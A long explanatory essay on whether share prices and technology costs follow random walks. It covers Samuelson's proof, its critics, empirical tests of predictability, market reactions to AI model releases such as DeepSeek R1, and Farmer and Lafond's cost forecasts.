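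Now suppose the firm will publish an interim report halfway through the trial. Investors see a 25% chance that the report will be encouraging, which would raise the drug's chance of success to 50%, and a 75% chance that it will be discouraging, which would lower the drug's chance of success to 10%. The weighted average of these two chances of success is the original 20% (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%). The price will be $55 after an encouraging report and $19 after a discouraging one.

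| Interim report | Final result | Price per share | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Drug works | $28, $55, $100 | 12.5% |
| Encouraging | Drug fails | $28, $55, $10 | 12.5% |
| Discouraging | Drug works | $28, $19, $100 | 7.5% |
| Discouraging | Drug fails | $28, $19, $10 | 67.5% |

From $28, the price has a 25% chance of rising $27 and a 75% chance of falling $9, so the average change is zero. From $55, it is equally likely to gain or lose $45. From $19, it has a 10% chance of gaining $81 and a 90% chance of losing $9, which again averages zero. Someone who saw the price fall from $28 to $19 would therefore have no reason to expect, on average, a rise or a further fall.

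The early report changes when the price moves, but not how much it moves overall. Without the report, the single jump has a variance of 1,296, or a standard deviation of $36. With it, the first step has a variance of 243 and the second has an average variance of 1,053, which total the same 1,296. The variances add even though the two steps are not independent, because a step that averages zero whatever came before it is uncorrelated with earlier steps. The square-root-of-time rule can therefore apply to a share price whose steps are quite different, provided important news arrives at a fairly steady pace.

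### Discoveries that investors already expect

Popper's point that we cannot predict future knowledge explains why prices are unpredictable in Samuelson's proof. Whatever investors can anticipate is already part of today's knowledge, and so part of today's price. Apart from the normal return, only what they cannot anticipate can move the price tomorrow.

Investors can pay for discoveries that nobody has thought of. Suppose a drug company's existing medicines justify a share price of $50, but the shares trade at $80 because its laboratories have a good record. Investors are paying the extra $30 for future medicines that no one can name yet. If the laboratories do about as well as investors expected, shareholders earn only a normal return. If a year passes without a discovery, the price will probably fall, even though the existing medicines haven't changed.

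For this reason, a share price need not rise in step with knowledge. In the invented industry from the previous section, investors who expected performance to rise by 4 points a year would pay for all the future gains at the outset. The shares would later beat the normal return only if discoveries came faster or mattered more than investors had expected. So share prices can follow a random walk even when the underlying technology has a strong and predictable trend.

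### Uneven steps and wrong prices

Samuelson's result allows uneven steps and changing volatility, because a martingale restricts only the average of the next step. The firm with one drug has both. The standard deviation of its next step is $45 after an encouraging interim report and $27 after a discouraging one. The steps aren't normally distributed either, since one can have a 10% chance of +$81 and a 90% chance of −$9. The price of a large company with hundreds of projects may come closer to Bachelier's model, because many small surprises partly cancel, but Samuelson's proof doesn't guarantee this.

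The proof also doesn't show that prices are correct. The expected change is zero according to the investors' own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the drug's real chance of success is 40% while investors believe it is 20%. They will still pay $28 and expect no change, but the price will rise by $18 on average when the result comes out, since 0.4 × $72 − 0.6 × $18 = $18. One trial could not reveal the mistake. Anyone who bought shares in a hundred similar companies would do very well, and others would probably notice. But the proof doesn't rely on anyone noticing, because it assumes from the start that investors have the right probabilities.

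Samuelson wrote that his result "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well", and admitted that he had wavered for years between finding it trivially obvious and finding it remarkably sweeping. Both reactions seem fair. The algebra takes three lines, and nearly everything of interest is in the assumption that the price equals a correct expected value. Delcey reports that by the 1980s Samuelson had come to think that the prices of individual shares were close to unpredictable, but that the market as a whole could stray far from any reasonable measure of underlying value.

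### Someone has to pay for the research

Correcting a wrong price takes research, which costs money. Suppose an analyst spends $1 million studying the trial data and finds that the chance of success is really 30%, which makes a share worth $37. If she can buy about 111,000 shares at $28 before her buying pushes up the price, her expected gain of $9 a share covers the cost of the study. But if the price rises to $37 before she has bought any, she has wasted her money and won't do another study. If nobody does such studies, nothing pushes the price away from $28.

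According to Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets*, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that an extremely efficient market would undermine itself, because it would remove the profits that motivate people to analyse companies. Prices must therefore be wrong by enough, and often enough, to cover the cost of the research that corrects them.

This qualifies Samuelson's result only slightly. The analyst profits from trial data that other traders haven't studied, so her success doesn't imply that anyone could have profited from past prices alone. After paying for the study, she may earn no more than she could in another job. Even so, perfect randomness would be suspicious. Holbrook Working, a Stanford economist who had observed random-looking commodity prices in the 1930s, wrote to Samuelson in 1961 that his best tests had found no significant departure from randomness. He concluded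 that the tests weren't good enough, since no actual market could be perfect.

### Frydman and Goldberg's objection

A more fundamental objection is that investors can't know the right probabilities because there are none. Frydman and Goldberg (2010), in *Efficient Markets*, argue that no single probability model can describe a market whose participants keep learning, and they quote Popper in support.

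A company's dividends ten or twenty years from now depend on technologies nobody has invented yet, new ways of running firms, and policies governments have yet to adopt. Economists usually represent all this by adding a random error to a fixed path, such as dividend growth of 1% a year. Frydman and Goldberg object that this treats every surprise as a temporary deviation from a path the economist chose in advance.

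Popper's point also applies to investors. A share price depends on the news and on how investors interpret it, and their interpretations change. Suppose a model using last year's earnings and the current interest rate has described investors' forecasts well for some time. If many of them decide today that inflation matters too, the model stops working, even though nothing about the company has changed. Frydman and Goldberg think nobody could have listed in advance the models that investors might adopt, or the chances of switching between them.

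On this account, Samuelson's derivation assumes away everything that makes a market useful. He gave investors the same probabilities at every date and assumed these were the true ones. Without the second assumption, the result is nearly a tautology, since it shows only that investors who set a price according to their expectations don't expect it to change. Samuelson raised some of these doubts himself, noting that he hadn't discussed where the probabilities were supposed to come from or in whose minds they existed.

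Frydman and Goldberg illustrate the problem with a market that expects dividends to grow by 1% a year when they actually grow by 2%. If the interest rate is 6%, investors using the standard formula for a steadily growing income will pay about 20 times the current dividend. The correct multiple is 25.5, so the shares are about a fifth too cheap. Investors who hold them will earn about 7% a year instead of 6%, and the price won't be a martingale.

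This is a large error in the price, but it would be very hard to see in the returns, so a price can look random even when it is far from correct. If monthly volatility is 4.2%, the figure Nau gives for the S&P 500, it would take more than seven hundred years of returns for the extra percentage point a year to exceed two standard errors. An analyst who studied the companies directly might notice sooner. But Frydman and Goldberg argue that dividend growth will change in unforeseen ways long before anyone could observe a fixed process for long enough to detect the error.

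In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's interview *What Can We Really Know About the Future of Stock Prices?*, Frydman concludes that any model that fits the data for a while will eventually become irrelevant. He thinks economists should limit themselves to qualitative predictions, such as that a company's share price tends to rise when its earnings rise. But he concedes that unforeseeable change may have only moderate effects for long stretches. An ordinary statistical model can then be a useful approximation, as long as its users keep testing whether it still works.

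The objection is strong against the claim that prices equal true values, but weaker against the claim that nobody can predict them. If no one can foresee how investors will revise their thinking, no one can profit by trading ahead of the revisions, and they will look like random steps. Unforeseeable change may therefore make prices harder to predict.

But surprises can be mostly good or mostly bad even when nobody foresees them. In the dividend example, investors are surprised year after year, nearly always pleasantly. Samuelson excluded this by assuming that investors knew the right probabilities. Someone who accepts Frydman and Goldberg's argument can't make that assumption, and needs another reason to expect that one-sided surprises won't last.

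### Prices that leave no safe way to get rich

Shafer and Vovk argue that share prices can follow a random walk because traders quickly buy any bargain. Samuelson's reasoning also uses this idea, but it begins with the "expected future price". Shafer and Vovk reject that term because they see no need for a correct probability distribution of future prices. Their hypothesis is that no one trading at the market's prices can become very rich without risking bankruptcy.

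*From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) connects this hypothesis to an old idea about what probabilities mean. Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, argued in 1843 that the only predictions about the world we can draw from a probability model are that events with minute probabilities won't happen. In 1939 Jean Ville showed that this principle can be restated in terms of betting. The chance of ten heads in a row with a fair coin, for example, is 1 in 1,024. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets everything on heads each time, at fair odds, ends with $1,024 if all ten tosses land heads and with nothing otherwise. So predicting that a very unlikely event won't happen amounts to predicting that a gambler who bets on it this way won't get very rich. The betting version also makes sense where there are prices to bet at but no probabilities, as in a stock market.

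Shafer sets out the market as a game between two players. One is Investor, who starts with $1. The other is Market, who stands for everyone else who trades. Each day of the game goes as follows:

1. Investor chooses how many shares to hold. The number can be negative, which means betting on a fall.
2. Market announces a new price, which can be anything.
3. Investor gains or loses the number of shares multiplied by the change in price.

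Investor may follow only strategies that avoid bankruptcy. The rules involve no probabilities, and Market can move the price for any reason, such as an invention, a new theory about inflation or a panic.

S is the sum of the squared daily price changes so far, and G is the square of the net price change since the start. For a coin-toss walk, S and G are equal on average. Shafer shows that they must also be roughly equal in this game, or else Investor can get rich.

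Suppose Investor holds two shares for every dollar the price is above its start, and sells short two shares for every dollar it is below. If the price is a dollars above its start and then moves by b dollars in a day, its squared distance from the start goes from a² to (a + b)², an increase of 2ab + b². Investor's 2a shares earn 2ab, which is that increase minus the squared daily change, b². Over all the days, these profits add up to exactly G − S.

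Investor can use this in two ways, each of which relies on a limit to how the price will behave:

- **Momentum.** If Investor can count on S staying below some number E, the strategy is to hold the position just described, divided by E. Investor's capital is then 1 + (G − S)/E, which can never be less than G/E and so can't fall below zero. If G ever reaches a larger number D, the dollar has become at least D/E dollars.
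- **Contrarian.** If Investor can count on G staying below D, the strategy is to take the opposite position, divided by D. The capital is then 1 + (S − G)/D, which can never be less than S/D. If S reaches a larger number E, the dollar has become at least E/D dollars.

Suppose the price starts at $100 and moves by $1 a day for 100 days, so that S reaches 100. If it rises every day, it ends at $200, G is 10,000, and the momentum strategy turns $1 into $100. If it alternates between $100 and $101, G never exceeds 1, and the contrarian strategy turns $1 into at least $100. If the farthest it gets from its start is about $10, as the square-root-of-time rule predicts, neither strategy earns much.

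Investor doesn't have to know which pattern will occur, because putting 50 cents into each strategy still produces about $50 in either extreme case. Not knowing E and D reduces the return further, since Investor has to spread the money over several guesses, but a hundredfold gain is large enough to absorb that reduction.

The people on the other side of these trades lose whatever Investor gains, so they have good reason to avoid prices that make the strategies profitable. To support the idea that they can, Shafer uses a theorem about a simpler game, in which a forecaster announces the probability of a yes-or-no event and an opponent bets against it. The forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, and the size of the bet varies smoothly with the announced probability. If the opponent would bet on "yes" at low probabilities and "no" at high ones, the opponent must bet nothing at some probability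 in between, and the forecaster can announce it. If the opponent would bet on "yes" at every probability, the forecaster can announce 100%, where a bet on "yes" can't win anything. So the forecaster can always prevent the opponent from gaining, whatever the outcome. Shafer concludes that Market can "more or less" do the same against Investor.

This answers much of Frydman and Goldberg's objection. Prices will still spread out roughly as a random walk does even if the causes of price changes keep shifting in ways that no probability model captures, provided that traders take easy profits when they see them. The same reasoning fits the dividend example. At $1 a share, an extra 1% a year would take centuries to make anyone rich, so it can persist, while a price that rose every day for 100 days would attract traders almost at once.

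### Limits of the argument

The result is only approximate. If the price in the example moved $20 from its starting point instead of $10, the momentum strategy would turn $1 into $4, which is a good return but not enough to call impossible. Shafer claims only that the two quantities have the same order of magnitude. A forecaster who wants a 95% range needs a more precise result and an estimate of how large the daily changes will be next year. The game doesn't provide that estimate, so the forecaster has to make it from past data and hope that volatility stays about the same.

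The hypothesis may also be false for a particular market. Shafer and Vovk stress that anyone who asserts it has to name the market and the unit in which to count gains, because each choice gives a different hypothesis to test. By Nau's figures, the S&P 500 rose about 58-fold between January 1950 and July 2009, so an investor could have become rich in dollars by holding the index, with no borrowing and no risk of ending below zero. Relative to the index itself, the same investor gained nothing. Over long periods, the hypothesis is more plausible when gains are measured relative to the index, as a claim that nobody can safely do far better than the market as a whole.

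Shafer and Vovk's version is at least simpler to test than Samuelson's. To check whether prices equal expected values, researchers have to specify the probabilities used to calculate those values. If the test fails, they can't tell whether the market is inefficient or their probability model is wrong, which economists call the joint-hypothesis problem. Shafer and Vovk avoid this problem because they can use any strategy that doesn't risk bankruptcy as a test.

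However, passing such a test would not show that prices reflect information about companies. Shafer thinks economists have often talked past one another because the usual efficient-markets hypothesis combines the claim that prices reflect this information with the claim that nobody can beat the market. Some economists, such as Burton Malkiel, think the failure of money-making strategies vindicates the whole hypothesis. Others, such as Robert Shiller, think any evidence that prices move without news refutes it. Both kinds of evidence could be sound, since mood could partly drive prices without giving anyone a safe way to get rich.

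Finally, both Samuelson's argument and the game depend on trading. If everyone expected a share price to rise by 10% next month, they would buy today, and most of the rise would happen today. But the cost of solar panels can fall by 10% a year for decades even when everyone expects it, because nobody can get next year's cheaper panels today. If technology costs also turn out to move like random walks, competition among traders can't be the reason.

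## How well does a random walk describe real share prices?

Over days and weeks, the direction of share prices is close to unpredictable, as a random walk implies. The model is less accurate about the size of price movements and about returns over decades.

The simplest test is whether a rise today makes a rise tomorrow more likely. The correlation between successive changes is positive if they tend to continue, negative if they tend to reverse, and zero for a random walk. In 1953 the British statistician Maurice Kendall calculated these correlations for weekly share indices and commodity prices, and most were close to zero. In 1965 Fama did the same for daily changes in the 30 shares of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The average correlation was about 0.03, and all were within about 0.12 of zero.

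Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line forecast from the other can account for. So even for the most predictable of Fama's 30 shares, yesterday's change accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in today's. A trader relying on such a forecast would struggle to cover the costs of buying and selling.

### The variance ratio

Correlations for single shares can miss a pattern that runs through the whole market, because each company's own news adds so much noise. In *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, Lo and MacKinlay (1988) looked for such a pattern using the variance ratio, which is the variance of two-week changes divided by twice the variance of one-week changes. For a random walk, the ratio should equal 1, because two-week changes have twice the variance of one-week changes.

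Suppose weekly changes have a standard deviation of 2%, and so a variance of 4. If the changes in two successive weeks are uncorrelated, the variance of their total is 8. If their correlation is 0.3, the variance is 4 + 4 + (2 × 0.3 × 4) = 10.4, because good weeks tend to follow good weeks and bad weeks tend to follow bad ones. The variance ratio is then 10.4/8 = 1.3. For two-week changes, the ratio is always 1 plus the correlation.

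Lo and MacKinlay found a ratio of 1.30 for an index of American shares over the 1,216 weeks from September 1962 to December 1985. This index gave every company equal weight, however small. The correlations were very different for other groups of shares:

| Shares | Correlation between successive weeks |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of companies, as a portfolio | 0.42 |
| All companies, equally weighted | 0.30 |
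| Largest fifth of companies, as a portfolio | 0.14 |
| Average single share | −0.03 |

Lo and MacKinlay's test rejected the random walk because successive price changes were correlated. Changing volatility alone doesn't explain the result, because they designed the test to allow for it and for price changes that don't follow a bell curve.

One possible cause is that small companies' shares don't trade every day. Their recorded prices reflect market-wide news late, which makes the index look predictable even if nobody could have traded at the old prices. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that this could create a weekly correlation of only about 0.02 if 10% of shares fail to trade on a typical day, and 0.17 under the unrealistic assumption that half fail to trade.

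Weekly returns are therefore inconsistent with a strict random walk, but this is less useful to traders than it sounds. The correlation was strongest in the smallest companies, whose shares are expensive to trade in quantity. The test generally didn't reject the random walk for the indices when it used four-week changes instead of weekly ones. *Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random Walk Behavior of Stock Prices* (Yilmaz, 2004) extended the weekly tests to September 2003 and found that prices came closer to a random walk as companies grew larger and their shares easier to trade.

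### Can anything predict the whole market?

Besides past prices, economists have used dividends, company earnings, interest rates and many other variables to try to predict whether shares will beat safe investments. Goyal and Welch, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, noted that a typical paper fits a formula to a stretch of history and reports that it fits well. They instead ran hindcasts, in which each forecast could use only data available at the time. None of the variables would have helped an investor do better than the naive forecast that the future return would equal the past average.

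Their 2008 article made this the standard test, and economists then proposed new variables. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 of them, along with the original 17, on data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer fitted even the historical record once the later years were included. Half of the rest performed poorly in hindcasts. That leaves about nine new variables at most, and the three economists describe only a small number of variables as still doing reasonably well on both tests. With 46 variables tested, a few might pass by luck.

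A variable with a real effect on returns can still fail a hindcast because the effect is too weak to use. Suppose a variable accounts for 2% of the variation in yearly returns, and a forecaster estimates its effect from 30 years of data. The error in that estimate typically adds about one-thirtieth, or 3.3%, to the variance of the forecast errors, which is more than the 2% the variable removes. The forecaster would do better to use the past average. With 100 years of data the variable would help slightly, but only if its effect stayed the same for the whole century.

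### Patterns that fade after publication

A pattern in prices may also disappear because someone discovers it and others trade on it, whereas a comet's orbit doesn't change when astronomers publish it.

McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested this idea on 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. Each predictor is a measurable feature of a company, such as its size or recent share-price performance, that researchers had linked to later returns. For each one, McLean and Pontiff sorted shares by the feature and followed a portfolio that bought the most promising fifth and bet against the least promising fifth. They compared its returns in three periods:

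| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 323 months | 0.58% |
| After those years but before publication | 56 months | 0.40% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% |

Each predictor's returns were an estimated 26% lower than in its earlier record once the original data ended, and 58% lower after publication.

The timing of the fall helps separate three explanations. If researchers searched until they found patterns that arose by chance, the returns should vanish as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone publishes. If the returns are fair compensation for risk, publication should make no difference, because informed investors would still demand that compensation. If the returns come from pricing mistakes, they should shrink when traders read about them. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most the first 26 percentage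 points of the fall to luck, because some traders probably saw drafts before publication, and at least the other 32 points to investors who learned from the research.

Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have weakened every pattern. But the studies appeared at different times, so McLean and Pontiff could compare published and unpublished predictors in the same month. They still found a 53% fall in returns after publication. Trading in the affected shares increased after publication, and so did bets against the shares that the research identified as overpriced. Returns fell less where the shares were costly or risky to trade, as one would expect if traders were correcting pricing mistakes where they could do so cheaply.

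There is evidence that publication causes less of the decline in returns than this suggests. Unpublished trading rules that a computer finds by searching company data also lose about half their returns after the years used to find them. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper from an investment firm, finds that the drop in returns relative to risk has grown by about 5 percentage points with each later year of publication. Faster copying by traders could explain this, but so could researchers testing more patterns until some fit by chance.

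An investor who relies on a published pattern should expect roughly half the reported return, before trading costs. A predictor's historical average return is like a base rate that people can change by acting on it. Investors' methods may also become less profitable as others copy them. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, observe that Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, far outperformed the S&P 500 from 1965 to 2002 but not from 2003 to 2022. They suggest imitation as a major reason, though the company had also become much larger, which makes bargains harder to find.

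### Forecasters against simple benchmarks

Makridakis and colleagues organised the M6 competition to test forecasters on events that hadn't happened yet. From March 2022 to early 2023, teams made 12 rounds of forecasts about 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares. For each of the 100 assets, a team gave the probability that its return over the next four weeks would fall in the top fifth, the second fifth, and so on. The naive forecast gave every fifth a 20% chance. Teams also chose a portfolio, which the organisers compared with holding all 100 assets in equal amounts.

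Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the naive forecast over the whole competition, 47 (28.8%) beat the equal portfolio after adjusting for risk, and 11 (6.7%) did both. If forecasting skill and investment success were unrelated, we would also expect 6.7% to do both (23.3% of 28.8%). Makridakis and colleagues likewise report no clear connection between the two.

Three teams beat the naive forecast in all 12 rounds, which is unlikely to be luck alone. But a team could do this without knowing which way any price would move. A volatile share is more likely than a steady one to finish in either the top or the bottom fifth, so a forecaster who can tell volatile shares from steady ones can improve on a forecast of 20% for every fifth. No team's portfolio beat the equal one in every round. A single year is too short to separate skill from luck in investing, and 39 of the teams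 submitted forecasts only once, which the organisers reused for the rest of the year.

Professionals have had similar trouble. CFA Institute's *Dumb Alpha* (2015) describes research by Markus Spiwoks and colleagues on analysts' forecasts of share indices, interest rates and exchange rates in four countries, three and twelve months ahead. None beat a forecast of no change. About 98% of the interest-rate forecasts were closer to rates on the day analysts made them than to rates on the day they were meant to predict.

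The best-known result of this kind concerns exchange rates. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested models that explained the dollar's value by money supplies, interest rates, national incomes and trade balances. They gave the models the actual later values of these quantities, which no real forecaster could have known, but at horizons of up to a year the models still did no better than a random walk. Even accurate knowledge of the future economy was apparently not enough to predict how traders would respond to it. In a 2013 survey of later research, Barbara Rossi reported some successes, for instance with models that include how central banks usually set interest rates, but these varied with the currency, the period and the horizon. A random walk without drift remained the hardest benchmark to beat.

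Language models are a newer forecasting method, but tests on past data can make them look better than they are. A model's training text from 2024 may include what happened to a share in 2022, so its "forecast" for 2022 isn't a true hindcast. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 news headlines from after its training data ended. Its ratings helped predict how prices drifted over the following days, mostly for small companies and bad news. Profits from trading on the ratings shrank as more investors adopted language models, much as McLean and Pontiff found for academic research.

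### Nvidia and DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific problems. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). DeepSeek also reported spending only about $5.6 million on computing to train the underlying model, excluding earlier research and experiments.

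A week later, on Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by 17%. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* put the loss at $593 billion, more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street. Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing, AI companies would buy fewer chips.

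Nvidia's share price presumably already reflected some chance that AI would become much cheaper, even though nobody could have forecast R1's methods. The price fell because investors came to see this as more likely or more harmful to Nvidia.

Selling could have been reasonable even though demand for AI chips didn't fall over the next eighteen months. Suppose a collapse in demand would halve Nvidia's value, and investors raised its probability from zero to about a third. The price should then drop by about 17%, even though the collapse would probably never happen. The delay is harder to reconcile with the idea that prices reflect public information immediately. R1 had been available for a week, and Taboga notes that prices moved only after outside analyses and data on its popularity had circulated. The week also fell in earnings season, so DeepSeek may not have caused all of the movement in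 technology shares.

In an example from *To Trade or Not to Trade* (2025), a language-model trading agent recommended selling Nvidia on 30 January, citing the threat from DeepSeek. The share price had fallen three days earlier, so it was too late to profit from the news.

Past reactions to AI releases were also a poor guide to the next one. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a strong model, Kimi K3. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5%, the same as around the DeepSeek release. But Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while two rival Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga attributes this to Kimi K3 not being especially cheap, which made its release news about competition between AI companies more than about demand for chips. That is plausible, though other events were moving markets in the same days, including renewed conflict between the United States and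 Iran.

### Do bond prices reflect expectations of powerful AI?

If share prices include expected discoveries, other prices might show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at long-term real interest rates, which are rates minus inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in thirty years, or if they expect AI to kill them. Either belief should reduce the supply of loans and push interest rates up. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong.

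*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; 2026 version) measured how yields on US government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures, so yields fall when bond prices rise. On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds.

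To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured yields around those. After correcting for testing many kinds of bond, they found that falls as extreme as the real ones would arise by chance about 4% of the time in the 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time in the 30 days either side. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, the change in yields was small enough to be chance. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares showed a clear pattern.

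If each release made transformative AI seem closer, Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest a move in the opposite direction. In a standard model, the average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the growth effect would add up to a loss of 1.5 points of yearly growth, which is hard to believe.

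Other economists have explained the fall without such pessimism. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans drops to nearly zero. In such models, most of the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares, while those who rely on safe bonds become poorer and want to save more. Another possibility is that AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

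In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied 47 model releases, 23 of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the model. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one, and the effect across all releases was close to zero. Investors might expect open and closed AI to distribute the gains differently, but the technology is so similar that Björkegren allows the pattern may have nothing to do with AI.

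If the falls in yields around closed releases are real, they also challenge the random walk. When the yield on a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at the end drops by 0.1 percentage points, its price rises by about 1%. A trader who bought such bonds shortly before each release would have made money repeatedly, which shouldn't happen unless the news kept surprising investors in the same direction. For now, the evidence suggests that bond investors may be paying attention to AI. It doesn't show whether they expect AI to make the world richer, and a low interest rate is weak evidence that they expect little to happen.

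### Volatility, crashes and long-run returns

Little of this evidence would help a trader guess whether a large company's shares will rise or fall next week. But people also use random walks to estimate how bad a crash could be or how much a pension will be worth, and those estimates depend on parts of the model that fit real prices much less well.

Share price volatility changes over time, which Lo and MacKinlay described in 1988 as a growing consensus among financial economists. Large movements, up or down, tend to follow other large movements, so the size of tomorrow's change is partly predictable even when its direction isn't. A forecaster who uses average volatility during a crisis will give a range that is far too narrow.

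Extreme movements are also much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Norton notes that, under a bell curve, a movement of more than six standard deviations should occur about once in 500 million periods. On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by just over 20%. A monthly standard deviation of 4.2% implies a daily one of about 0.9%, so the index fell by about 22 standard deviations.

Changing volatility explains some of these extremes. Suppose that daily price changes have a standard deviation of 0.7% on the 90% of days that are calm and 2.5% on the 10% that are turbulent. The standard deviation over all days is then about 1%. Movements of more than 5% would occur about once a year, nearly all of them on turbulent days. A forecaster who assumed a single bell curve with the same overall standard deviation would expect one about every 3,000 years.

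The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot proposed a more radical alternative, in which daily, monthly and yearly price changes have distributions of the same shape but different scales. Extreme changes don't average out over longer periods as they would in an ordinary random walk. In some versions the variance is infinite, so the variance ratio and the square-root-of-time rule are meaningless. Infinite variance may be too strong an assumption, but using a bell curve to estimate the risk of ruin is a serious mistake.

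The long-run return is the hardest part to test. In 1981 Robert Shiller compared about a century of American share prices with the dividends companies later paid. If a price is a good forecast of future dividends, the true value of those dividends equals the price plus an error unrelated to it, so the true value should vary more than the price. Shiller found instead that prices varied more, and were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain.

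Shiller's calculation assumed that dividends vary around a fixed trend and that investors always require the same return. Critics replied that if dividends follow a random walk, investors are right to treat each change as lasting, and prices should vary much more than Shiller's method allowed. The assumption of a constant required return matters more for forecasting. If investors sometimes accept lower returns, they will pay high prices even when they expect no extra dividends, and returns over the following years should on average be lower than usual, which a random walk with a fixed drift doesn't allow for.

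In 1987 Fama and Kenneth French estimated that past returns could predict 25 to 40% of the variation in returns over periods of several years, because gains and losses partly reversed. But the pattern comes largely from the Depression and the Second World War, and data from after the war show little sign of it. A century contains only twenty separate five-year periods, too few to tell whether the pattern is real. American records also leave out countries whose markets closed for good.

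Investors therefore have reason to doubt that the drift is fixed, but they can't reliably forecast how it will change. Dividend ratios and interest rates performed poorly as predictors when tested on past data. For a saver planning thirty years ahead, the past average may still be the best single forecast, but it needs a wide margin of error.

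## Can the results of invention be forecast as a random walk?

The costs of many technologies move much like a random walk with drift, and forecasters who treat them that way have done fairly well, within wide margins of error. Competition among traders can explain this pattern in share prices, but not in technology costs. The drift also matters more here than for shares over a few weeks, because a forecaster who left it out would predict that solar panels will never get cheaper.

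The main test is Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They concede that forecasting innovation might seem an oxymoron, because people think of innovation as new and unanticipated. They therefore forecast only what technologies cost, rather than the inventions themselves.

### Fifty-three technologies, six years of data each

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs (in a few cases prices) for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer, milk and dozens of industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 that had become cheaper by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they ran hindcasts up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting date, using only the latest six years of data available at that date. This produced 6,391 hindcasts.

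Their model is the random walk with drift from the first section, applied to the natural logarithm of the cost. With a drift of −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% in a typical year. To make a forecast, they averaged the last five steps and projected that average forward from the latest cost. They preferred this to fitting a straight line because it forecast better on average, especially over short periods.

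The technologies differed enormously in their drifts and volatilities:

| Technology | Drift | Typical yearly change in cost | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | −2% | 0.02 |
| Crude oil (excluded) | +0.01 | +1% | 0.07 |
| Nuclear electricity (excluded) | +0.13 | +14% | 0.22 |

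Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. A straight line relating volatility to the rate of improvement accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility among the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

Many individual forecasts were far off, as one would expect from six years of data. More usefully, Farmer and Lafond could estimate beforehand how large the errors would be.

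### How forecast errors grow

Suppose the forecaster has m past steps and looks h years ahead. Farmer and Lafond divide each forecast error by the volatility estimated from those m steps, so that milk and DNA sequencing can share one scale. If the steps are independent and follow a bell curve, the average squared error on this scale is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h inside the second bracket comes from future shocks, whose variances add up from year to year.

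The h²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m steps, so its variance is 1/m times that of a single step. The forecaster adds the estimated drift h times, which multiplies the error by h and its square by h². Clements and Hendry's formula for the random walk contains the same two terms.

The fraction at the front accounts for the volatility also being an estimate. With only five past steps, the costs are sometimes unusually steady by luck. The estimated volatility is then too small, and an ordinary forecast error looks very large when divided by it. The fraction equals 2 for five steps but only 1.07 for 33. The formula works only with more than three steps.

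| Years ahead | Average squared error, 5 past steps | Average squared error, 33 past steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 60 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 200 | 34.3 |

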